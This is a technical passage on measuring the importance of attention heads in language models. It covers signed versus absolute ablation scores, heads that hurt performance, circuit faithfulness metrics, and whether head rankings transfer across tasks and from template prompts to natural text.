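| X | −0.3 on every input | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Z | Random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

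W ranks first on the signed average and last on the absolute and squared averages. Yet W is the only head of the four whose removal makes the model worse overall. Someone pruning by the absolute average would remove W first and keep X, even though X only hurts performance.

The squared average equals the square of the signed average plus the variance, so it gives more weight to rare, large effects. A head with an effect of 2 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest has a squared average of 0.04, above W's 0.01, although its absolute average is only 0.02.

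Researchers have used the positive-only average to score heads for individual languages. It gives V a score of 0.25, the same as a head that is worth +0.5 on half the inputs and never hurts performance. Dividing by the number of helpful inputs instead of n would raise V's score to 0.5. However, a head that helped on only one input in a thousand would then be scored on that input alone.

The scores also depend on whether the absolute value comes before or after averaging. Taking it afterwards gives V a score of 0 and X a score of 0.3. This order is useful for finding heads with a consistent effect in either direction.

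### What noise does to an absolute average

If a head's effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, their absolute average is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. Z therefore scores 0.16 and outranks W.

More data doesn't solve this. With 10,000 independent inputs, the signed average for Z has a standard error of 0.002, but the absolute average stays at 0.16. Some of the noise can come from the replacement activation, since resample ablation brings in information from an unrelated input. Averaging the effect over several replacements for each input, before taking the absolute value, reduces the noise from the replacement.

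V and Z both have a signed average of zero, but V may be worth studying. If V helps on one recognisable kind of input and hurts on another, splitting the inputs by kind will reveal two consistent effects. No split will reveal consistent effects for Z on new data.

### The absolute value in gradient scores

The absolute average entered the study of attention heads through the pruning score of Michel and colleagues. They multiply each head's output by a switch ξ_h, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is off, and measure how steeply the loss L changes with the switch:

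I_h = average over x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reports that taking the absolute value of each input's slope before averaging is crucial, because large positive and negative slopes would otherwise cancel. Effects within a single sentence can still cancel, because the slope for one input is already the sum of the head's contributions at every token position.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They point out that after enough training the slope averages about zero, so its signed average is a poor measure of importance, while its absolute average still reflects how much the slope varies. For an attention head, scaling the output is equivalent to scaling the output matrix W_O, which training has already adjusted until small changes stop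 helping. The signed average slope on the training data should therefore be near zero for every head, however important.

This argument doesn't apply to ablation. The loss can be flat around ξ_h = 1 and still rise steeply as ξ_h approaches 0, so removing a head can have a large and informative signed effect. Molchanov and colleagues did report better accuracy when they pruned by absolute rather than signed change in loss, but they worked with image networks and retrained them during pruning.

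Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a translation model and reported the signed change in BLEU. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the eight encoder heads with a statistically significant effect, four raised BLEU when removed, by 0.15 to 0.24 points. The largest loss was 0.53, from removing L0H5. About one of 96 tests should pass their significance threshold by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all four gains.

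A head that improves half the translations and worsens the other half might not change the BLEU score, so the other 88 heads may do more than the paper suggests when it describes most heads as redundant. Michel and colleagues got better results when they pruned heads in order of I_h than in order of single-head score differences. But the two orders also differ in their metric and in whether the scores are normalised within each layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping signs.

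### Heads that hurt one task

A negative signed average shows that the model does better without the head on the inputs tested. The head may still be useful elsewhere, as L10H7 is on web text.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for heads that hurt performance in three models of about 3 billion parameters. For each model and task, they zeroed each head separately, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new examples. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and the others ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points. Some of the small gains may be noise. On the programming task, for example, 1.6 points is eight problems out of 500.

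They also proved that successful training can produce a head like this in a toy attention model with three heads. Two tasks share an input feature U, which is always +1 or −1. Task A requires the model to ignore U, while task B requires it to multiply U by a. The model has to use one weight for both tasks, and the weight that minimises the combined squared error is a/2.

When a = 2, the weight is 1 and the squared error is 1 on every input. Removing a head that carries only U changes the error to 0 on task A and 4 on task B, so the head's effect is −1 on task A and +3 on task B. On an equal mix of the two tasks, the signed average is +1 and the absolute average is 2. Training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one head, and U is alone in its head with probability 4/9.

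Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this conflict explains their results in real models. They report results for each set of heads only on the task they chose it for, so the results don't show whether the same heads help on other tasks.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by SHAP values, which estimate each head's contribution to a prediction. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values corrected more wrong answers than it introduced, but accuracy collapsed once the number of zeroed heads passed a threshold that varied by task. Zeroing random heads instead made accuracy decline gradually.

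### Heads that copy false examples

Some heads hurt performance only on certain inputs within a task. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification prompts in which every solved example had a wrong label, assigned consistently. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones.

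They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. Copying what such a head attends to gives the right answer only if those labels are correct. They chose the top five heads on an artificial dataset about plants, sports and animals. On that dataset, the five raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04.

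Zeroing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, and accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly. The benefit was less consistent when only half the labels were wrong. The gap shrank by 15.1% on average but grew on some datasets.

If a head hurts performance only on prompts with wrong labels, its signed average depends on how many prompts have them. Suppose removing the head raises accuracy by 10 points on those prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the rest. Its signed average is then negative only if more than one prompt in 11 has wrong labels.

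### Calibration and harm on all inputs

A head that reduces overconfidence, as L10H7 does, can have a negative average effect on the logit difference and still reduce the loss overall. Such a head works by responding to another component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which component A affects the output directly, while component B reads A's output and partly cancels it. Ordinary patching can't distinguish this case from one in which A acts only through B. Path patching can, because it changes the input to one later component at a time and so tests A's direct effect on the output separately.

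Harm across the whole training distribution would be harder to explain, since training could have reduced the loss by shrinking the head's output. If shrinking it slightly doesn't help but removing it does, the loss must rise before it falls as the output shrinks. That is possible in a non-linear model, but demonstrating it requires ablating the head on text like the training data, and a gain on one benchmark is not enough.

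### Facilitating, interfering and irrelevant heads

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) scores all the heads of a model together. It gives each head a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, freezes the model's weights, and adjusts the gates to minimise the loss on a task. A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, so the paper fits the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a small push towards 1 (G⁺) and once with a small push towards 0 (G⁻).

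| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

The gates minimise the loss over the whole dataset, so effects on different inputs can cancel, as they do in a signed average. Head V could therefore easily appear irrelevant.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, common-sense and mathematics tasks. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Depending on the model and task, 0% to 1.3% of heads had an interference score of at least 0.5 in every run, and 13.8% to 59.2% did in at least one run. Facilitating heads were more stable in mathematics, where 18.3% to 38.3% qualified in every run, but no more than 1.5% did on syntax.

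Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head may facilitate or interfere depending on which other heads are active. They confirmed that switching off interfering heads raises the probability of the right answer, but they ran this test with the G⁺ gates already suppressing other interfering heads. Removing the same heads from the intact model might have a different effect.

### How suppressing heads develop

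*Copying Before Suppression* also looks back through the training of three Pythia models (160M, 410M and 1B parameters), tracing the heads that help with IOI by lowering the repeated name's logit. Early in training, all three models prefer the repeated name. The 160M model does worst at step 2,000, when it prefers the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts and has an average logit difference of −0.75. Its loss on ordinary text falls steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so average loss does not reveal the problem.

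Part of the cause is a set of heads that copy the repeated name. At that stage, 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model were classed as harmful because replacing the head's output raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over two other names. When the outputs of a chosen set of these heads were replaced with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference on new prompts rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

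L8H9, which later becomes the 160M model's main suppressing head, at first puts less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name. A thousand steps later, it puts 85% there. Ablating it in the fully trained model cuts the logit difference by 2.66, although the model still prefers the correct name on 78% of prompts. Copying the trained parameters of L8H9 into the early model raised that model's logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. Similar transplants in the other two models also reversed the preference. Across the three models, a single head's parameters closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final models.

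### Circuits that score above 100%

To compare a circuit with the full model, Mueller and colleagues use the ratio

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that they ablate every component. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, made up of +6 from helpful heads and −2.5 from negative heads, and that ablating everything leaves 0. If the effects simply add, a circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the negative ones scores 6/3.5, or 171%. A circuit with helpful heads worth only 3.5, and no negative heads, scores exactly 100% although it omits much of the mechanism.

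Mueller and colleagues therefore separate two goals. They rank components by signed score when they want a circuit that performs the task well, and they average f over many circuit sizes, where higher is better. When they want a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, they rank by absolute score and average the distance between f and 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also uses absolute scores, because signed selection would give a circuit that performs better but leaves out components that are important because of their negative effects.

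The first measure can far exceed 100%. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) selected connections by signed gradient-based scores in three small models, and the average f ranged from 1.06 to 5.62. The highest value came from Gemma-2 2B on IOI, where the circuits' average effect on the logit difference was more than five times the full model's. These circuits therefore described the model's normal behavior poorly.

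Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking connections by absolute score could select too many with negative scores, so they reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with positive scores. Used alone, this brought circuits closer to the full model in three of six validation tests and moved them further away in the other three. The sign of a score can also be unreliable. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of connections scored positive in some resamples of the data and negative in others.

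Even the distance between f and 1 can be small because errors on different prompts cancel. In the earlier example, the circuit keeps 37% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 137% on the rest, so f is only 0.13 from 1, but the average of the distances on individual prompts is 0.50. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as an average of per-example distances.

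KL divergence from the full model also counts overshooting as an error, but it penalises overshooting less than undershooting when the full model is confident. With only two possible answers and a full-model logit difference of 3.5, a circuit with a logit difference of 6 has a KL divergence of 0.05, while a circuit with a logit difference of 1 has 0.21, although both are off by 2.5.

KL divergence also fails to detect omissions that cancel. If a circuit leaves out helpful heads and negative heads that would have changed the same logits by equal and opposite amounts on every prompt, its output matches the full model's and the KL divergence is zero. Finding the missing heads then requires ablating heads one at a time in the full model, with a metric that can show when a head hurts performance, such as the logit difference.

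## Whether important heads carry over from one task to another

Ranking every head in a large model is slow, so researchers would like to rank heads on one task and reuse the ranking on others. They can check whether this works in three ways:

- Correlation: rank all the heads on task A and on task B, then compare the two orders. The usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
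- Overlap: take the K highest-ranked heads on each task and count how many appear in both lists.
- Transfer: prune the model with a mask chosen on task A, then measure its performance on task B. Two comparisons are needed, one with B's own mask and one with a random mask of the same size.

The tests work for any two sets of inputs, including the same task in two languages. Different tests can give very different results for the same pair of tasks.

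### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose a model has 100 heads, and tasks A and B rank them in the same order except for head Y. Y ranks 80th on A and first on B, which pushes 79 other heads down one place. With d as the difference between a head's two ranks,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (100 × (100² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (79² + 79) / 999,900 = 0.96

The top-20 lists for tasks A and B also share 19 heads. But pruning the 30 heads ranked lowest on task A removes head Y. If the model can't do task B without Y, this pruning ruins its performance on B despite the near-perfect correlation and overlap.

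A low correlation can also coexist with perfect transfer. Suppose two tasks need the same 30 of a model's 100 heads, but the order of importance within those 30 is reversed between the tasks, as is the order within the other 70. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.26, yet pruning the 70 lowest-ranked heads by either ranking produces the same model.

Two random lists of K heads from a model with N heads share K²/N heads on average, so the overlap between two tasks' lists of important heads has to be compared with that baseline. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) sets K to about √N, which makes the overlap expected by chance about one head. According to the paper, dividing the observed overlap by chance exaggerates the result in large models. If half of each list is shared, the overlap is 6 times chance in a model with 144 heads but 16 times chance in one with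 1,024. The paper therefore also reports the fraction of heads shared. One of its significance tests shuffles heads only within their layers, which helps to distinguish tasks that use the same heads from tasks that only use the same layers.

For transfer, we can put both comparisons into one number:

transfer = (A's mask on B − random mask on B) / (B's own mask on B − random mask on B)

A value of 1 means that A's mask works as well as B's own, and 0 means that it works no better than a random one. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses a simpler ratio, which divides the score of another task's circuit by the score of the task's own circuit. That is reasonable for circuits that keep only 2.5% or 5% of a model's connections, because a random circuit of that size would probably preserve very little. The ratio can mislead when pruning is light. If B's own mask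 keeps 95% of performance and a random mask keeps 90%, a mask no better than random still scores about 0.95.

### Early evidence

In 2019, Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second test set from a different domain, both for their translation model and for BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both cases, the effects of removing each head on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. Michel and colleagues called these heads "universally" important. But only the kind of text had changed, so the result is weak evidence about whether important heads carry over to other tasks.

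Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, 2023) tested OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks. They scored heads with an absolute gradient measure like that of Michel and colleagues, then removed the lowest-ranked heads 10% at a time. Using each task's own ranking, they found that average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

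Rankings of heads by importance agreed only weakly across tasks. With five solved examples in the prompt, correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.47. All were statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of about 0.04 would be. The lowest values all involved ReCoRD, a reading task with long passages.

Bansal and colleagues also compared head rankings for the same task with different numbers of examples in the prompt. The average correlation was 0.41 between one and five examples, and 0.37 between zero and five. Many pairs of different tasks had correlations about as high, so differences between tasks aren't the only reason for the low correlations. Unreliable scores may have lowered all of them.

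The transfer tests show a clearer difference between tasks. Bansal and colleagues pruned the model for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of common sense, using ReCoRD's head ranking. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed until half the heads were gone, but it had fallen sharply by 70%. Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA and 76% of those for Winogrande, where chance would give 30%. Pruning 70% of heads by ReCoRD's ranking still removes about 400 of COPA's 1,382 highest-ranked heads, which explains how it could reduce accuracy despite the overlap.

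The problem disappeared when the prompt contained five examples. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that the important heads converge across tasks when the prompt contains examples.

They also averaged the scores from all 14 tasks and tested the resulting ranking on two new tasks. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 points of the accuracy with MathQA's own ranking. This is weak evidence of transfer, because all the accuracies were between about 20% and 26%, and guessing among five options gives 20%. The average ranking transferred less well to LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

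### Heads that many tasks use

Some heads perform simple operations that are useful in many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives induction heads and duplicate token heads as examples, and contrasts them with specialised components such as neurons that detect French. Results from OPT-66B are consistent with this. Bansal and colleagues scored each head on how strongly it shows the attention pattern of an induction head. When they removed the 20% of heads that mattered least across 14 tasks, the remaining heads still accounted for most of the model's total score.

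A head can also be in every task's circuit without doing anything specific to those tasks. Li and Subramani found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks, but only three were heads and the rest were MLP blocks. One of the heads, L4H10, is an attention sink, meaning it puts most of its attention on the beginning-of-text token. The other two attended to words relevant to whichever task the model was doing.

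Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, found similar sharing in four video transformers, each with 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they mean-ablated a random quarter of the heads and trained a simple classifier on the model's output. A head's score was the average drop in accuracy across the trials that ablated it. They ranked heads by their scores on action recognition, then removed the top quarter and tested the model on three other tasks: identifying activities with different musical instruments, judging whether an object moves left or right, and judging whether an action succeeds.

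| Model | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome | Correlation, Action and Object | Shared top heads, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 | 0.61 | 57 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 | 0.43 | 51 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 | 0.43 | 46 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 | 0.17 | 34 |

The four task columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points. An overlap of 24 heads would be expected by chance. Removing the bottom quarter of heads instead changed accuracy on the three other tasks by between −5.2 and +8.9 points, so the ranking on actions is informative about those tasks.

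It is hard to say how much the heads' importance carries over between tasks, because the table doesn't show how far accuracy falls on each task when its own top heads are removed. The columns also aren't directly comparable. Direction and Outcome have only two possible answers, so accuracy on them has less room to fall.

Tasks may share important heads partly because those heads help the model tell videos apart. When Yang, Liu and Nie kept only the top half of the heads, the distances between the model's representations of different videos stayed much closer to the original than when they kept only the bottom half. A classifier for almost any task would perform worse if those distances collapsed.

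The same study shows why comparing single-head scores can't replace a transfer test, which removes many heads at once. In V-JEPA, removing a set of heads that attend over short distances did more damage than removing the same number of the highest-scoring heads.

### Mask transfer in a vision-language model

*MWOP* (2026) reports one of the most complete transfer tests, on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The study splits each of the model's 784 heads into three parts: image tokens attending to image tokens, text tokens attending to image tokens, and text tokens attending to text tokens. It uses absolute gradients to score each part separately on four types of task: general questions about images, reasoning about diagrams and science problems, reading text in images (OCR), and locating a described object (grounding).

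The rank correlations between task types were 0.88 to 0.98 for image-to-image attention, 0.70 to 0.93 for text-to-image and 0.55 to 0.91 for text-to-text. Reasoning was the outlier on text-to-text attention, where its correlations with the other three types were 0.55 to 0.60.

The researchers then chose a mask using each task type and tested it on all four. Every mask removed 40% of the image-to-image parts, 60% of the text-to-image parts and 10% of the text-to-text parts. Each pruned model then received the same short round of further training. The table shows each pruned model's performance as a percentage of the unpruned model's.

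| Mask chosen on | General | Reasoning | OCR | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100.2 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 100.2 |
| Reasoning | 97.9 | 99.3 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| OCR | 99.8 | 98.5 | 100.6 | 100.8 |
| Grounding | 100.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| All four | 100.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 100.3 |
| Random | 96.0 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 81.8 |

Most masks transferred well. The exception was the reasoning mask on OCR, which did no better than a random mask. Its transfer score was (90.3 − 90.5) / (100.6 − 90.5) = −0.02. The same mask scored 0.95 on grounding, so it wasn't a bad mask in general.

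The OCR mask transferred to reasoning, where it scored 0.92, but the reasoning mask failed on OCR. A correlation doesn't show this asymmetry because it is the same whichever task comes first. The asymmetry may arise because reading text in an image requires fine visual detail that the reasoning questions seldom need, while questions about that text still use many of the heads needed for reasoning.

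The failure probably comes from the parts that process the image, even though the rankings for those parts had correlations of at least 0.70. When the researchers randomly chose which image-to-image parts to remove, OCR performance fell to 95.3%, and when they randomly chose text-to-image parts, it fell to 96.0%. Text-to-text attention is a less likely cause, although the reasoning ranking differed most from the others there. The masks removed only 10% of those parts, and choosing that 10% at random left OCR performance at 100.0%. As in the example with head Y, misplacing a few heads can do damage while barely changing the correlation.

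Text-to-text attention mattered for reasoning under heavier pruning. Removing 40% of the text-to-text parts instead of 10% lowered reasoning performance from 99.5% to 97.1%, while grounding performance rose slightly.

The mask chosen on all four types of task used each part's best rank on any one type, which protected parts that mattered for only one. It worked well on all four, although it also used four times as much data as the others. Since all the models were trained further after pruning, the table shows only the damage that remained after this training. The study gives one figure for each mask, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

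OCR, LAMBADA and ReCoRD all require a model to pick particular words out of a large input, which may be why masks failed to transfer in these cases. But there are only three cases, and masks from other tasks hurt performance on OCR and LAMBADA, while in the ReCoRD case it was ReCoRD's own mask that failed on other tasks.

### Separating shared heads from task-specific ones

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, reached a seemingly opposite result, with little overlap between the heads for different tasks. They wanted to merge several copies of a model, each fine-tuned for one task, and needed to know which heads were specific to which task. Since many heads are active on every task, they compared each head with its own average:

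selectivity of head h on task t = (A_ht − μ_h) / μ_h

Here A_ht is the average size of the head's output on task t, and μ_h is the mean of A_ht over all tasks. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a head's output sizes on four tasks are 10, 10, 10 and 14, its mean is 11 and its selectivity for the fourth task is 0.27. A much weaker head with sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 3 has a selectivity of 1 for that task, so it ranks higher.

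Li and colleagues compared the 20% of heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that were most selective for each of four tasks (coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety). The overlap was low for many pairs of tasks but moderate between coding and mathematics. Heads selective for coding and mathematics were more common in deeper layers, and those selective for safety in shallower ones.

Part of this separation comes from the formula. A head's selectivities sum to zero across the tasks, so a head above its average on one task must be below it on another. With only two tasks, no head could be selective for both. The scores also depend on which tasks are in the set. A head used for both coding and mathematics looks less selective for coding when mathematics is included in its average.

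A simple model shows how the high correlations in *MWOP* and the low overlaps in *CASS* can both be right. Suppose a head's score on a task is

score of head h on task t = g_h + s_ht

where g_h is the head's general usefulness and s_ht is specific to the task. If the specific parts are independent and equally variable, the ordinary correlation between two tasks is

correlation = variance of g / (variance of g + variance of s)

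If g has a variance of 9 and s has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.9. But if we subtract each head's average over four tasks, g disappears and the correlation becomes −1/3. The same scores can therefore make the tasks appear to share nearly all their important heads or hardly any, depending on whether we subtract the average. The moderate overlap between coding and mathematics is more informative than the low overlaps, because it appears despite the subtraction.

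The model also helps explain why masks often transfer well until pruning becomes heavy. A light mask can be limited to heads that score low on every task. A heavier one starts to remove heads with little general usefulness, and some of these may be essential for another task. This fits the ReCoRD results, where pruning by the ranking did little harm at 50% but a lot at 70%. It also fits the finding that task-recognition heads overlapped widely between datasets, while task-learning heads overlapped less. In real data, though, measurement noise would also count as part of s, so a low correlation doesn't prove that task-specific heads exist.

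The masks in *CASS* undo the changes that fine-tuning made to a head but leave the original head in place, so the paper doesn't test the effect of removing a head. The specialised copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept an average of 97.5% of their performance under their own masks, which also covered MLP neurons. This supports using the masks to filter fine-tuning changes, but it doesn't show whether a coding mask would reduce performance on mathematics.

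### Calibration data for preserving reasoning

The inputs used to score heads for pruning are called calibration data. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when these inputs don't match the ability a researcher wants to keep. They ablated the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct one at a time and measured the rise in loss on three sets of reasoning problems. They converted each head's score into a factor between 1 and 10, multiplied the size of each of the head's weights by that factor, and removed the weights with the smallest products. Important heads could still lose some weights, but they were better protected than others.

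When Sheth and colleagues scored heads on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the pruned models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. But they tended to do worse on GSM8K's mathematics problems and ARC-Challenge's science questions, particularly when 20% of their weights were removed. The evidence is limited because the paper describes this comparison only in words, without giving scores.

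Its main results compare the method with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. After 20% pruning, Llama-3 scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge with the head-based method and 43.9% with Wanda, but on GSM8K it scored 65.4% with the head-based method and 72.1% with Wanda. Both methods used the same reasoning problems for calibration, so these differences reflect the scoring method and not the choice of data. The scores are also erratic, as Wanda's GSM8K accuracy was 59.5% after 10% pruning but 72.1% after 20%.

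Transfer can fail even between versions of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits that kept 5% of the model's connections on variants of the tasks used to find them. In seven of 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other.

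## Head importance on template prompts and on natural text

Most of the rankings described so far come from template prompts, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, nouns or numbers. Ordinary text rarely looks like this. When an article calls for the same skill, the model may rely little on the head that ranked first on the template and heavily on heads that played no role there.

### What a template fixes

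Ablation and patching work best when the researcher knows the right answer and has a second prompt for comparison. Templates provide both. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject-verb agreement using generated pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The first needs a singular verb such as "is", and the second needs a plural verb such as "are".

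Two template prompts can differ only in "guard" and "guards", which are one token each, so every word has the same position in both prompts. A researcher can copy a head's output from one prompt to the other, position by position, or average it over hundreds of prompts. Two passages of ordinary text don't line up like this. In ordinary text, the only right answer is also the word the writer used, even where several others would have fit as well.

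However, researchers can't use a template to test anything it holds constant. In this example, the subject is always the second word, so a head that attends to the second word would score as well as one that finds the subject. A head that handles longer sentences or other word orders isn't needed, so its score will be near zero. The choice of comparison prompt narrows the test further. A template can also make an occasional behaviour look constant, as IOI does with copy suppression in L10H7.

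### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined what individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do across a broad sample of text. They used Anthropic's HeadVis tool, which displays which words a head attends to. They knew two of the heads from earlier work on narrow tasks.

One early-layer head measures line width. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model compute the line's length. In the broader sample, the head also attended from the second part to the first in years and words that the tokenizer had split, such as "1" and "776" or "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples and formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the head's activations. Prompts about line breaks would show only one of them.

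The second head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples in the broader sample was a multiple-choice question. It seems to have a more general role, attending to content that the model has marked as relevant and copying it when the model is about to use it. Luger and colleagues saw this in a dialogue and in code for classifying sentiment, as well as in multiple-choice questions. They suspect these are all one behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

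A head like this can have very different scores on a template and on ordinary text, even if both scores are accurate. Its average effect on ordinary text is

average effect = Σ_k f_k e_k

where f_k is the share of tokens in context k and e_k is the head's mean effect on those tokens. Suppose that removing the head raises the loss by 2 nats on multiple-choice answers, which make up one token in 10,000, and by 0.05 nats on the 5% of tokens where the model reuses earlier content. The first context contributes 0.0002 to the average and the second contributes 0.0025. Multiple-choice answers then account for only 7% of the head's average effect, although a multiple-choice template would give it a score of 2.

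The third head attends between places, people and teams, and Luger and colleagues couldn't tell why from ordinary text. They found a clue in sentences they wrote themselves. In one, the head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all five were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others.

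The pattern is much harder to see in ordinary text. Some of the head's top examples aren't about places, and in others all the places belong to the same region. In a passage about Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the unrelated word "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. The head was again linking a country to something that didn't belong to it, but the words alone don't show this.

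This third case is a good argument for templates, because constructed sentences isolated a mechanism that had not been visible in ordinary text, though they probably capture only part of what the third head does with places. A template was useful even for the line-width head. By putting different years into one fixed prompt, the researchers found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

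All these findings concern attention and the information that drives it. Luger and colleagues didn't ablate the heads, so the findings don't show how much the model's predictions depend on each behaviour.

Artificial tests can also miss part of what induction heads do. The usual test, on repeated random tokens, covers only exact matches. In a poem, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the sound instead of the word. Luger and colleagues found that a score based on exact matches doesn't track this looser kind of induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head that passes the random-token test but also matches patterns such as a month followed by an animal, which the test doesn't reveal.

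### Different templates for one task

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested whether GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use the same circuit for all the templates of a task, as they could if templates only changed the wording. The tasks were agreement, IOI and greater-than. The researchers took 1,000 prompts per task and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They scored connections between components, not whole heads, and compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

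The agreement test used 15 sentence structures, each in a singular and a plural version. The two groups of prompts mentioned earlier come from this test in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Circuits also differed by template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

One possible reason is the position of the noun that determines the verb. After "The teachers the parent", the next verb agrees with "parent", so the information is already at the last word. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb agrees with "senators", so the model has to move that information across several words. The two prompts would then depend on different heads, although both test agreement. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

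It does report what happened when the researchers swapped the circuits for these two prompts. The circuits had 712 and 754 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.126. That means they shared about 164 connections, roughly nine times as many as chance would give. The table shows the probability of the correct verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
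|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second prompt's circuit still worked fairly well on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit failed on the second, with a result of −0.22. The paper describes this failure as pushing the model in the opposite direction, but it may mean only that the circuit did nothing. The test fixes every connection outside the circuit at its value on the comparison prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that carried no useful information would also give a negative result.

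The overlap was higher in small models trained on Python code. In the task of choosing the matching quotation mark, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.21 to 0.38, depending on the model. For telling "else" from "elif", the average was 0.32 to 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's connections, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their connections, so an index of 0.21 to 0.45 corresponds to 35% to 62%.

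Some of these code models had been trained to use few non-zero weights, which might have forced them to use one circuit for every template. Models with fewer non-zero weights did show more overlap between templates, but they also showed more overlap between different tasks, so they may simply have been reusing the same few connections for everything.

The paper concludes that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because one can always write another template. That conclusion depends on whether circuits with different connections also work differently.

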